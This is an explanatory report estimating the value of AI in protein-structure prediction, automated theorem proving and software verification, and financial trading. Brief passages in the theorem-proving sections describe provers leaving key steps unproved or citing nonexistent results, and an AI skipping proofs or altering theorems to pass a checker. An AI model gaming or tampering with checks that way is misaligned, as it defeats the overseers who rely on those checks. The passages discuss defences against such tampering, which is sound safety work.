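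Teams that adopt AlphaFold 2 submit almost 50% more structures, yet the archive grows no faster. Suppose 1,000 teams each submit 10 structures a year, and 100 of them adopt AlphaFold 2 and increase to 14.7. If the other teams' output stays the same, the yearly total rises by only 4.7%, from 10,000 to 10,470. There are at least three ways to interpret the difference between the adopters' increase and the archive's growth.

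- The tool caused the whole increase. The field's total then goes from 10,000 to 10,470, a rise of less than 5% that is easy to miss in figures that vary from quarter to quarter.
- The tool helped the adopters win grants and time on X-ray machines that other teams would have had. The adopters gain 470 structures, the other 900 teams lose 470, and the total stays at 10,000.
- The tool did nothing. The 100 teams had just hired people or won grants, would have reached 14.7 anyway, and also happened to be the kind of team that tries new software.

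Economists call the third possibility selection. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson tried to remove it by matching adopters with researchers who had similar records, but a record does not show who has just won a grant. They say they cannot rule out selection or prove cause and effect.

There is direct evidence of selection. According to Hill and Stein, Zhengyi Yu found in a 2026 paper on AlphaFold 2's effects on individual scientists that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt it, and that adoption then widened the gap in citations between the most cited researchers and the rest. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson report from a 2024 version of the study that adopters gained 8% in citations and studied longer, more complex and less familiar proteins, but did not publish more papers.

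Another finding suggests that the small rise in papers per researcher reflects selection. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found gains of about the same size among people who took up other new methods in structural biology, as one would expect if energetic researchers adopt whatever is new. Submitted structures rose more among AlphaFold 2 adopters than among adopters of those other methods, so a general taste for novelty can't explain all of that rise. AlphaFold 2 could plausibly have caused some of it through molecular replacement. The true effect on adopters is probably between zero and 45%.

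The total gain across the field matters more in judging a restriction than the gain to the laboratories that adopted structure prediction, because part of their gain may have come at other laboratories' expense.

### What the database adds to the program

In a case study for EMBL-EBI, Frontier Economics compares the present with a world that has AlphaFold 2 but no AlphaFold Database. Losing only the database would be a much smaller loss than losing AlphaFold 2, since researchers could still run the code themselves.

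For someone who needs a single structure, the database of AlphaFold 2 predictions saves the trouble of installing the software and finding a computer to run it. It is worth more to someone who wants to search millions of structures for a particular shape, because few laboratories could afford to predict them all. The database therefore provides only part of AlphaFold 2's value. That part would be a suitable estimate of the loss from a rule that left the program legal but banned publishing its predictions in bulk, but it would understate the loss from a rule against training such models.

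### Drugs

Chemists looking for a drug can use a protein's structure to simulate which molecules are likely to fit the protein before they make any. Once they have a promising molecule, they can use the structure to see where a change might improve the fit. But they first need to know that the protein plays a part in a disease, and they cannot learn that from the structure alone.

Hill and Stein looked for an early sign of new drugs in ChEMBL, a public database of tests of whether molecules act on specific proteins. They found no detectable rise in tests on previously unsolved proteins through 2024. Their best estimate is a rise of 2%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 22% to a rise of 34%. The data are therefore compatible with no effect or with one as large as the effect on basic research. ChEMBL also lacks many drug company tests, which are kept private.

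One possible explanation is that biologists still know too little about what the newly predicted proteins do. If so, the recent growth in papers linking these proteins to disease may lead to drug research later. Hill and Stein think this is more likely than another explanation, that experimenters had already worked out the structures of all the proteins worth targeting. They doubt the second explanation because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of them.

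Drugs also take years to develop. In 1989, researchers published the structure of HIV protease, an enzyme the virus needs to copy itself. American regulators approved the first drug designed to block it in 1995, which was exceptionally fast because they had created shortcuts for the AIDS epidemic. At the same speed, a structure first seen in July 2021 would lead to an approved drug in 2027. The usual 10 to 15 years would put it between 2031 and 2036. The lack of such a drug in 2026 is therefore very weak evidence that none will come.

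Isomorphic Labs, the company with the closest ties to AlphaFold, has not yet tested a drug in people. Alphabet spun it out of Google DeepMind in 2021, and it designs drugs with AlphaFold's successors. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had promised clinical trials by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, and Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic raises $2.1 billion to scale AI-driven drug discovery* (2026) reported the same target in May. On 17 November, pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026) reported that no candidate had entered trials. In its own announcement that day, Isomorphic Labs (2026) mentioned positive results from preclinical work, which precedes human testing, but gave no date for a first trial.

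In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs said IsoDDE, its private successor to AlphaFold 3, was more than twice as accurate as that model on a hard test of predicting how proteins and drug-like molecules fit together. The Pharma Letter's *Isomorphic Labs* points out that nobody outside the company has replicated such results. Even if the results are correct, a molecule that fits its target perfectly can fail because it is toxic or because blocking the target does not help the patient.

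A drug counts towards the value of AlphaFold only if someone shows that it would have arrived later, or not at all, without the predicted structure. Successful trials by other companies that design drugs with AI would not be enough to show this either, because they may use one model to choose the target and another to design the molecule, and the target may be a protein whose structure experimenters solved decades ago.

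### No published money value

Nobody appears to have published a monetary value for AlphaFold alone. Frontier Economics' totals cover all of EMBL-EBI's resources. Hill and Stein count structures, papers and drug tests, but do not estimate their monetary value. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson say the economics of AI in research spending still needs to be studied.

The valuation of Isomorphic Labs does not measure what AlphaFold 2 has been worth, because investors are paying for profits they hope to make from private software and future drugs, whereas AlphaFold 2 is free. pharmaphorum estimates that the company is worth $50 billion on paper, though Isomorphic would not disclose a figure, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

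A rough calculation shows what a proper estimate would have to settle. Before AlphaFold 2, curators recorded about 21,000 papers a year on unsolved proteins. An increase of 22% would be about 4,700 papers a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each takes $200,000 of research:

4,700 × $200,000 = $940 million a year

If AlphaFold 2 let the same researchers produce all of these papers on top of their other work, and the papers are worth what such research normally costs, the gain is $940 million a year. If the researchers only switched from one protein to another, the gain is the difference in value between the new work and the work they gave up, which is $94 million a year if the new work is 10% more valuable.

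The two estimates differ tenfold, and current evidence does not show which is closer to the truth. Hill and Stein describe their result mainly as a change in the direction of research, which favours the lower estimate. Neither estimate counts drugs or the people who use AlphaFold 2 to design enzymes or vaccines. A single important medicine that reached patients a few years early could be worth more than either estimate.

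## What automated theorem proving is worth, and what danger it carries

A computer can check every step of a formal proof and reject the proof if any step fails, so people can use proofs from an AI system that is often wrong. By contrast, a biologist who gets a protein structure from AlphaFold 2 still needs an experiment to be sure it is right. Engineers can also use formal proofs to show that a program does what its designers specified.

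### How a computer checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs as code. Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Isabelle are the best known. A small program called the kernel checks the steps, so anyone who trusts the kernel doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof.

An AI prover works with the checker in a loop:

1. A person or another AI system writes the theorem in the proof assistant's language and leaves the proof blank.
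2. The model writes a proof.
3. The checker runs it. If a step fails, the checker returns the place, the error and the goal that still needs a proof.
4. The model revises its proof and tries again, until the checker accepts it or the budget runs out.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) gives a tiny example in which a model tries to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. The model splits this into two goals and mistakenly uses P to prove Q. The checker rejects that line and reports that Q is still unproved, which shows what the model needs to fix.

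The checker cannot verify that the theorem is the one people meant to prove. Google DeepMind's prover once solved Lean versions of two old problems about the "density" of sets of numbers. "Density" has several technical meanings, and mathematicians then decided that the Lean versions used the wrong one. They corrected the statements, and the prover solved both problems again.

### Nine Erdős problems out of 353

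That prover is called AlphaProof Nexus. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model, writes its proofs. The model can pass smaller goals to AlphaProof, a specialised prover for olympiad-level mathematics, and build on a shared pool of partial proofs, which a cheaper model ranks by how promising they look.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an AI proof system on 353 open problems from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős's collection. The system solved nine (2.5%), at a computing cost of a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The system also proved 44 of 492 conjectures (9%) from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences.

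The few hundred dollars covers only the problems that the system solved. Tsoukalas and colleagues say that finding out which problems it could solve was itself a large expense, but they give no total. If each of the 344 failures had cost $500, they would have cost $172,000 together, adding about $19,000 to the cost of each solved problem.

The failures also show why the checker matters. The system often moved the whole difficulty of a problem into a helper statement and left that statement unproved. At other times it relied on "known results" that do not exist. A reader might have missed either flaw in an ordinary written proof, but Lean does not accept proofs with gaps.

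### What a checked theorem is worth

Automated theorem proving most clearly saves experts' time. In an earlier DeepMind project, an AI system wrote solutions to Erdős problems in ordinary mathematical language. According to *LeanMarathon* (2026), only 13 of 200 graded solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". If an expert needs ten hours to judge each solution, finding those 13 takes 2,000 hours, or about 154 hours per correct solution. With formal proofs, the expert can ignore everything the checker rejects and read only the statements of the theorems that pass. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, this means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages for ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026.

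The theorems themselves are harder to value. A few have a visible use. For instance, AlphaProof Nexus proved a faster guaranteed rate for an optimisation algorithm and found the settings that achieve it. Most of the OEIS conjectures probably matter to very few people. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that for 47% of them the catalogue lists no reference to any work on the underlying sequence, and that one prolific mathematician proposed 37%.

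Replacement cost is a poor measure of value here, as it was for protein structures. If a mathematician would need a week, at $3,000, to settle each of the 44 conjectures, the replacement cost is $132,000, but few people would have paid even $3,000 to settle one. A proof of an important conjecture could be worth far more, mostly because of its new ideas, but a machine-written proof that nobody understands supplies fewer of them.

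### What it costs to prove a program correct

Software has better cost figures, and most of them trace back to seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can access which memory and hardware. Its developers proved in Isabelle that its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as specified. The original proof assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

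The proof took about 20 person-years, or 36,000 hours at 1,800 working hours a year. That is about four hours of expert work for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that the whole project took 25 person-years, including design, new tools and new libraries, and that repeating it would take fewer than ten.

microkerneldude (2016), in *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff*, a blog post from within the seL4 team, gives the cost of design, code and proof as less than $400 a line, leaving out one-off spending on tools. A similar kernel without a proof had cost only two to three times less. Taking $400 as the price with a proof, the price without one is about $133 to $200, so the proof added about $200 to $267 a line. For 8,700 lines that comes to between $1.7 million and $2.3 million.

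According to an industry rule of thumb that Trustworthy Systems quotes, conventional high-level security certification costs $1,000 per line of code, or $8.7 million for seL4, and gives less assurance. All these figures come from people who want verification to spread and are at least ten years old. They also describe experts working on a small program that they had designed with the proof in mind.

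Proofs must also be updated when the code changes. When the team added one new feature to the kernel, updating the proofs took about a person-year, according to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026). That is a twentieth of the original effort.

### When a proof pays for itself

Verification is worth its cost if

number of failures it prevents × cost of each failure > extra cost of the proof

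Suppose the proof costs an extra $2 million. For a carmaker that uses the kernel in its vehicles and would face a $100 million recall over a serious flaw, the proof pays for itself if it lowers the chance of that recall by more than two percentage points. For a shop running a stock-keeping program of the same length, where a bad bug costs $50,000, a proof would have to prevent more than 40 such bugs. That is hardly plausible, so the shop should test its program in the usual way and repair what breaks.

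If AI cut the extra cost to $200,000, the carmaker would need a reduction of only 0.2 percentage points, and the shop would need to prevent more than four bugs. The carmaker would have bought the proof anyway, so it would just save $1.8 million. Much of the new social value would come from programs between these two cases, such as software for medical devices or payment systems, whose owners could not justify a proof at the old price.

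### How far AI has cut the cost

Until recently, AI provers could write only part of a software proof. Kan and colleagues list earlier systems for Coq, which proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems their developers tried. The small specialised prover in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) proved 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems, compared with 27.06% for earlier work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reports up to 77.6% on another set of seL4 theorems.

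Kan and colleagues then gave the job to Claude Code, an ordinary programming assistant running on Claude Opus 4.7. They deleted the proofs of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in the core of Iris, a library that many projects use to verify programs whose parts run at the same time, and had the assistant write new proofs. It proved every lemma, 79% at the first attempt, in 380 hours of model time. It also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had proved barely one in eight.

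The model may have seen the original Iris proofs in training. Kan and colleagues respond that the new proofs differ from the old ones, except in trivial one-line cases, and that the assistant also proved 72 lemmas that had no Lean proof before. The 72 lemmas are the stronger evidence, but they are a small test, and Coq versions of that material were already public.

If an expert needed an hour per lemma, writing the Iris proofs by hand would take 4,257 hours, about 11 times as long as the model took. But experts had already written the definitions and divided the work into lemmas, which is a large part of the job. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (2025) makes the same distinction for systems written in the language Rust. The best models proved most individual functions once someone had specified them, but there was no evidence that they could turn the goal of a whole project into the right specifications.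 If writing proofs makes up 70% of the cost of verification and AI makes that part ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 63%.

These studies measure success rates and machine time. Kan and colleagues used a flat-rate subscription and give no cost in dollars, so their result cannot simply replace the figure of $400 a line. The falling ratio of proof to code cannot replace it either. Recent projects need five to ten lines of proof per line of code, where seL4 needed 20, but microkerneldude (2025), in *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification*, calls such comparisons misleading. One reason for caution is that proofs seem to grow with the square of the size of the statement being proved, so a project that proves less about a smaller program will look more efficient.

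Claims about the full cost of a verified product, including specification and upkeep, are mainly expectations. A speaker from Kry10, an operating-system company, told the seL4 Summit (2026) that AI was quickly lowering the barrier to entry. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls upkeep one of the biggest costs of formal proofs and was impressed by how language models handle changes that spread through many files. These are practitioners' impressions, and both companies sell related work.

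### If a rule stopped only the specialised provers

DeepMind's own tests suggest that mathematicians would lose little if a government shut down specialised provers such as AlphaProof but left general-purpose models and Lean alone. Tsoukalas and colleagues gave the nine solved Erdős problems to a basic version of their system that used only Gemini and Lean, and it solved all nine, while AlphaProof alone solved none. On the six problems where they compared costs in detail, adding AlphaProof made the basic version more efficient on two but not clearly better on the other four.

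The full system, with both AlphaProof and the shared pool of partial proofs, was two to five times cheaper than the basic version on two hard problems. Some of that advantage comes from the pool, which a rule against specialised provers would still allow. The test also covered only problems the full system had already solved, so it can't show how many of the nine the basic version would have solved in a search through all 353. On one of the two hard problems, every attempt by the newer prover in *h1* (2026) ended when Lean ran out of time.

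For a broader comparison, Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI tested general-purpose models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures, giving them a few simple tools and a budget of up to $50 per conjecture.

| System | Conjectures settled | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% | about $10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 |

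The average costs again leave out the failures. If Claude had used the full $50 on each of the 345 conjectures it failed to settle, its 147 successes would have cost about $127 each. The models were also slightly newer than the Gemini version in AlphaProof Nexus, which may explain part of the gap. DeepMind's mathematicians checked by hand that their 44 statements matched the original conjectures, but Adamczewski did not do this kind of review. These caveats are unlikely to reverse a lead of 147 to 44.

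General-purpose models have since moved on to harder questions. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results from an early version of the company's model Astra, all with Lean proofs. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result but did not say how often it had spent as much and failed. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. Lean can't detect uncredited borrowing, which lowers the counterfactual value of the AI's contribution.

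On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and the average published result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers cannot solve even approximately in reasonable time.

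Much of the batch is still unchecked. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after release because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that he expects most of the work to be right or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Other mathematicians could not follow some manuscripts at all. A senior mathematician in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) said that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected one immediately.

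A Lean proof does not settle every dispute. In September, OpenAI claimed to have solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and it formalised the proof. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), critics dispute both who deserves the credit and whether the formal statement captures the original question.

Even if many of the 722 manuscripts turned out to be wrong, the OEIS results would stand, because a checker accepted every one. For mathematics, then, the substitution share is probably close to 1 under a rule that covers only specialised provers. In software it is high for anyone who can send code to a leading AI company. A defence contractor may have to keep its code in-house, where its realistic options are a small specialised prover or an open-weight model. Kan and colleagues found that the open-weight model Kimi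 K2.6 matched Claude on 40 lemmas with short proofs, though it took seven times as long. It often failed on proofs longer than about 50 lines. Users who have to keep their code in-house would therefore bear most of the loss from such a rule.

### Proofs as a safeguard

AI systems now write code faster than people can review it. A company could require the AI to prove that each critical piece of code meets its specification, and have a checker reject any code without a valid proof. The company's engineers would then review the specification, which may be much shorter than the program.

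The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, set up its Safeguarded AI programme around a more ambitious version of this. Before an AI system could act on, say, an electricity grid, it would have to supply a proof that its plan keeps the grid within safe limits, according to a mathematical model of the grid. The proof would be only as reliable as the model. If the engineers left out how a transformer behaves in a heatwave, a plan could pass the check and still cause a blackout.

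There is some evidence that the simpler version works. Backlist's *AI-assisted formal verification of real C++ in the Monad execution client* (2026) relays a claim by Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, that leading AI models often missed bugs in its code during ordinary review but found them when they had to construct proofs about it. The claim comes without a controlled comparison. June Andronick of the seL4 Foundation told the seL4 Summit that the drafters of a European security standard for operating systems have accepted formal verification as a way to meet some of the standard's requirements. She had proposed the change herself, and her foundation stands to gain from it.

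The safeguard fails if the AI system can tamper with the check. Lean and Coq both have commands that let a user skip a proof, and an AI system might alter the theorem instead of proving it. Kan and colleagues blocked both automatically. Adamczewski went further and ran the model, the compiler and the final check in separate sealed environments, so nothing the model did on its own machine could change the result.

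Any safety that provers add counts against restricting them. A rule that delayed the verification of a widely used operating system by two years would leave it exposed for two more years to attacks that verification could prevent.

### Codebreaking and software flaws

Encryption relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and an AI system that found a fast method could expose messages and payments. The most relevant evidence so far is Anthropic's report, relayed by Willison, that Claude Mythos Preview found cryptographic weaknesses using $100,000 of computing. Anthropic was looking for weaknesses to report them, but a criminal or a foreign intelligence service could run a similar search. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and no comparable finding by a specialised prover seems to have been made public.

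One reason to expect specialised provers to help attackers less than defenders is that attackers can test their ideas without a formal proof. An attacker who thinks he has broken a cipher can try to decrypt a message, and one who thinks he has found a flaw in a program can try to exploit it. A defender wants to know that no attack of a certain kind exists, and he can never establish that by trying attacks one at a time.

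Provers would still help attackers. When a prover fails to show that a program is safe, the place where it gets stuck may be a real flaw, as Category Labs found. An attacker with a copy of the source code could run the same search and keep the result secret. This matters most for old software whose owners do not verify it or are slow to repair it. Nobody seems to have run a trial to measure how much provers help attackers.

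On present evidence, restricting specialised provers would remove very little of this danger, because the known results came from models the restriction would not cover. Limiting who may use the most capable general-purpose models for security work would address more of this danger.

### Does work on proofs make AI better at reasoning in general?

Training on proofs might also produce methods that make AI more capable at everything, which is one argument for bans that cover specialised systems. This is plausible for proofs in Lean, because Lean's checker can grade millions of attempts without human help, and a developer can train a model by rewarding the ones that pass.

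In the best-documented case, however, a general method improved mathematical performance. A model from OpenAI reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, writing its proofs in ordinary language and using no tools during the test. Asher (2025), writing on the Lean users' forum, stressed that the model did not use Lean and that its method was completely general.

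Hsu, one of the researchers on that project, told Scientific American that earlier reasoning models did best where a computer could easily check the answer, such as a single correct number. Proofs interested the researchers because a written proof can be mostly right, or right but badly explained, as can most of the work that people want from AI. Learning to judge proofs may therefore carry over to other fields. But OpenAI does this research on general-purpose models, so restricting specialised provers would not slow it.

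## What AI in finance is worth, and to whom

A trading program's profit is a poor measure of its social value, because some of the profit may be money that rivals would otherwise have made. The rest can be payment for a useful service.

Suppose a dealer stands ready to buy and sell a company's shares. He charges investors 5 cents a share and spends 4 cents on staff and systems. The owner of a trading program then replaces him, charging 3 cents and spending 1. Investors save 2 cents, the program's owner earns 2 cents, and the dealer loses his 1 cent of profit. The social gain is 3 cents a share, which is the fall in the cost of providing the service.

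A second program also earns its owner 2 cents a share, by reacting to news and buying from another trader before she can update her price. She loses those 2 cents, and the program costs money to run, so its social value is slightly below zero.

### Why it pays to know first

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, showed how large the gap between private and social value can be. In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn today and will receive 200 more next year if it is a good year (a 60% chance) or 80 more if it is a bad one. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit costs 0.3 units of today's corn if it pays out only in a good year, and 0.5 if it pays out only in a bad year.

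Now one person secretly learns that next year will be good. Her claims to 80 units of bad-year corn are worthless, but nobody else knows this, so she can still sell them for 40 units of today's corn and exchange that for claims to 133 units of good-year corn. She ends up with 333 units next year instead of 200. No extra corn has grown, so her neighbours will have 133 units less between them.

If everyone had learned the same news at once, nobody would have bought her worthless claims. Prices would have changed immediately and each person would have had 200 units, as before. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to be the only person who has it.

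The forecast becomes useful to the community once people can use it to decide what to produce. In Hirshleifer's example, each person can invest one unit of today's corn to get 2.5 extra units next year, but must choose beforehand whether the extra corn comes if that year is good or if it is bad. At the original prices, the bad-year option is worth 1.25 units and the good-year option 0.75, so everyone chooses the bad-year option. If they all learn that the year will be good, they switch, and each has 202.5 units instead of 200. Someone who learned it alone would have 337.5 units, a gain of 137.5, which is 55 times what each person gains from the public forecast.

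The value of AI in trading depends partly on whether people outside the market can use the more accurate prices. If a program detects a month early that a mining company is in trouble, the resulting fall in the share price may discourage investors from funding another mine. A lead of ten microseconds (millionths of a second) is too short to affect that decision.

### Races for out-of-date prices

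Most modern exchanges handle orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. Market makers, the traders who stand ready to buy and sell, leave offers on the exchange for others to accept. When the price of an index future jumps in Chicago, their offers on related shares in London are out of date. The market makers rush to cancel them before other fast traders can accept them. Economists call the profit from winning this race latency arbitrage, and traders call it sniping.

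Researchers had long struggled to measure how much high-frequency trading costs investors because standard market data record only orders that succeed. Chicago Booth's *How to Calculate How Much High-Frequency Trading Costs Investors* quotes the economist Eric Budish comparing the use of such data to watching Usain Bolt win the 100 metres without seeing the runners he beat.

*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange to identify the traders who lost races. The exchange sends a failure message when an order to buy or cancel arrives too late. The UK's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the data, which consisted of about 2.2 billion messages covering the 350 largest listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015.

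The team counted a race when at least two traders tried to accept or cancel the same offer at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed. At least one of them had to be trying to accept the offer. The time window averaged about 200 microseconds and was never longer than 500.

By this definition, the average FTSE 100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

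An average race was worth only about £2. Across all trading, race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of one per cent), so an investor trading £10,000 of shares would pay about 42p. Aquilina and colleagues agree that ordinary households need not worry about this when saving for retirement.

For large investors the costs add up. Market makers lost money on trades in races and made a little on other trades, so they have to charge everyone more to cover the losses. The team estimated how much more by dividing race profits by what investors pay market makers outside races:

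0.53 basis points ÷ about 3.2 basis points = about 17%

The numerator is larger than 0.42 because the same profits are spread over only the trades outside races. If exchanges changed their rules to end these races, trading could become about 17% cheaper by this measure.

The team put race profits at about £60 million a year for UK shares and about $5 billion a year for shares worldwide. The worldwide figure for 2018 ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how the team defined a race. Profits from bonds, currencies and futures would add to these totals.

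Much of the $5 billion that traders win is a transfer. The social loss is what firms spend trying to win, plus any worthwhile trades that investors give up because trading costs more. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the spending as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share $10 million of race profits a year, and either can buy a faster connection for $3 million. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race and makes $7 million instead of $5 million. If both buy it, they still share the $10 million and make $2 million each. Each firm does better by buying, whether or not the other does, so they spend $6 million and remain equally fast.

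### What the trading firms dispute

The industry's fullest reply is FIA EPTA's *FCA Occasional Paper "Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'"* (2020), which responds to an earlier version of the study. FIA EPTA represents 28 European firms that trade with their own money, so its members have a stake in the answer, but several of its objections are worth taking seriously.

The objection that would change the estimate most concerns races in which nobody tried to cancel the offer. These make up about 70% of the total. FIA EPTA argues that a market maker that did not try to cancel its offer was presumably happy to trade at that price. Leaving out these races, and the quarter of trading that takes place in closing auctions, lowers the UK figure from £60 million to £13.5 million.

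This reading fits poorly with the market makers' losses. Firms outside the top six tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of races, against about 35% for the top six, yet lost slightly more per race trade (1.9 basis points against 1.7). A trader who was content with the price should not lose money so consistently. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that slower firms learn that someone has accepted their offer before they realise it is out of date. When the team counted only races with a cancellation attempt, but allowed three milliseconds for it to arrive, about 85% of the races and of the estimated harm remained. The deduction for auctions is also doubtful, because the 2021 version already bases its UK figure on trading in regular hours.

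The two sides also disagree about how close together orders must arrive to count as a race. FIA EPTA notes that the fastest firms react in 29 to 50 microseconds, so an order arriving 200 microseconds after the first may be a response to something else. Its UK figure falls to £3.1 million when it tightens the limit to 50 microseconds and still counts only races with a cancellation. But a tight limit also leaves out slower firms that tried to win the same race and failed. The researchers' UK estimates run from about £30 million to £100 million with limits between 50 microseconds and three milliseconds and no cancellation required.

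FIA EPTA also complains that the study measures profits against the midpoint between the buying and selling prices, at which nobody can trade, and ignores the winners' costs. This could overstate the winners' profits. It affects the estimate of harm less, because a market maker who sold too cheaply is no better off if the buyer had high costs.

A better objection is that the data are old. Since 2015 the London exchange has changed its systems so that the two parties to a trade no longer hear about it before everyone else, which probably ended some races. The worldwide total is weaker still because it applies the London rate to exchanges with different rules, as Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge. Better estimates would need the same kind of messages from other exchanges, which are hard to get. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), a study of the Chicago futures exchange CME, notes that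 CME's public data omit failed attempts.

### Automation has also made trading cheaper

Even so, investors may be better off now than when people did the trading. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* cites a 2011 study by Hendershott and colleagues which found that algorithmic trading narrowed the spread, the gap between the prices at which investors can buy and sell. FIA EPTA says average trading costs fell by more than half in ten years, though its source is a chart for one class of orders in large American shares. Aquilina and colleagues also accept that the move to electronic markets has cut costs overall.

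Most of the fall, though, seems to have happened between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, when the fastest traders still measured their speed in milliseconds. Investors therefore got most of the benefit before firms began spending heavily to save microseconds.

This affects which restriction would be worthwhile. Suppose automation cut the cost of trading from 6 basis points to 3, and sniping accounts for 0.5 of the remaining 3. Banning automated trading would end the sniping but return the cost to 6. A rule that stopped only the sniping would lower the cost to 2.5.

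A narrower spread is an imperfect measure of social value. If a dealer cuts his spread from 5 cents to 3 and his costs stay the same, 2 cents moves from him to investors. The social gain comes from lower costs and from trades that would not have happened at the old price. Researchers can rarely see the gain from those extra trades in real markets, because they do not know how much each trader values a share.

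### An experiment that counted the gains

Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, avoided this problem by setting what each share was worth to each trader. Eight traders bought and sold shares in 20 rounds of 100 seconds each. Each share paid either 20 or 80 points, and public news partway through the round revealed which. Five traders got an extra 10 points for every share they held at the end.

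Whenever one of these five bought a share from one of the other three, the group was 10 points better off. The other three started with 20 shares between them, so trading could add at most 200 points a round.

One of those three had far more money and shares than anyone else. In some sessions a person played this large trader, and in others one of two algorithms did. The first algorithm constantly posted offers to buy and sell, like a market maker. The second posted nothing and accepted any offer that would make it a profit, including offers that the news had just made out of date.

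| Who played the large trader | Share of possible gains achieved | Average human trader's result |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 35% | (comparison group) |
| Algorithm that posted offers | 60% | About the same |
| Algorithm that accepted offers | 43% | Worse |

The algorithm that posted offers raised the measured social gain from about 70 points a round to 120 by helping shares reach the people who valued them most, but it kept almost all of the increase. The other algorithm's apparent improvement, from 35% to 43%, was too small for the team to count as a real change. It mainly moved money from people to itself, and it earned 49% more than the algorithm that posted offers. A firm choosing between the two on profit would therefore pick the one that was less useful to society.

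Both algorithms made prices more accurate and less volatile. A regulator who looked only at those measures would have approved of both, although one added nothing to the group's total and left people poorer.

Corgnet and colleagues did not put two algorithms in the same market. In a real market, several market-making programs would compete and might have to pass more of the gain on to investors. The experiment also left out the cost of building the algorithms. Its results are good evidence that the two kinds of trading have different effects on welfare, but the percentages should not be applied to the London Stock Exchange.

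### Fixed rules and machine learning

Neither algorithm in the experiment learned anything. The one that took people's out-of-date offers followed two instructions: check each new offer for a profit, and recheck every offer when news arrives. A real sniping program can be almost as simple. It might buy every related share offered below a certain price whenever an index future rises by a certain amount, and its success would depend mostly on fast equipment.

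Machine learning is useful where nobody knows the right rule in advance. A model finds patterns in past data and uses them to predict which shares will rise, which borrowers will repay or which card payments are fraudulent. Trading firms can combine a model with a fast program, for instance by using the model to set the program's thresholds.

A restriction on machine learning in finance could therefore stop a bank from using a model to detect fraud while leaving most of the speed race in trading unaffected. A limit on training compute would have the same problem, because the fixed rules used in that race need no training.

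### Forecasting share prices

The best-known test of machine learning for choosing shares is *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (2020), by Gu, Kelly and Xiu. It used decades of data on almost 30,000 American shares to compare how well several kinds of model forecast the next month's returns. Neural networks and models built from decision trees did best.

One measure of the forecasts' value is the Sharpe ratio, which divides an investment's return above that of a safe asset by how much the return fluctuates. Holding the S&P 500 share index throughout gave a ratio of 0.51, while using a neural network to decide when to hold it gave 0.77. A portfolio that bought the shares with the highest forecast returns and bet against those with the lowest reached 1.35.

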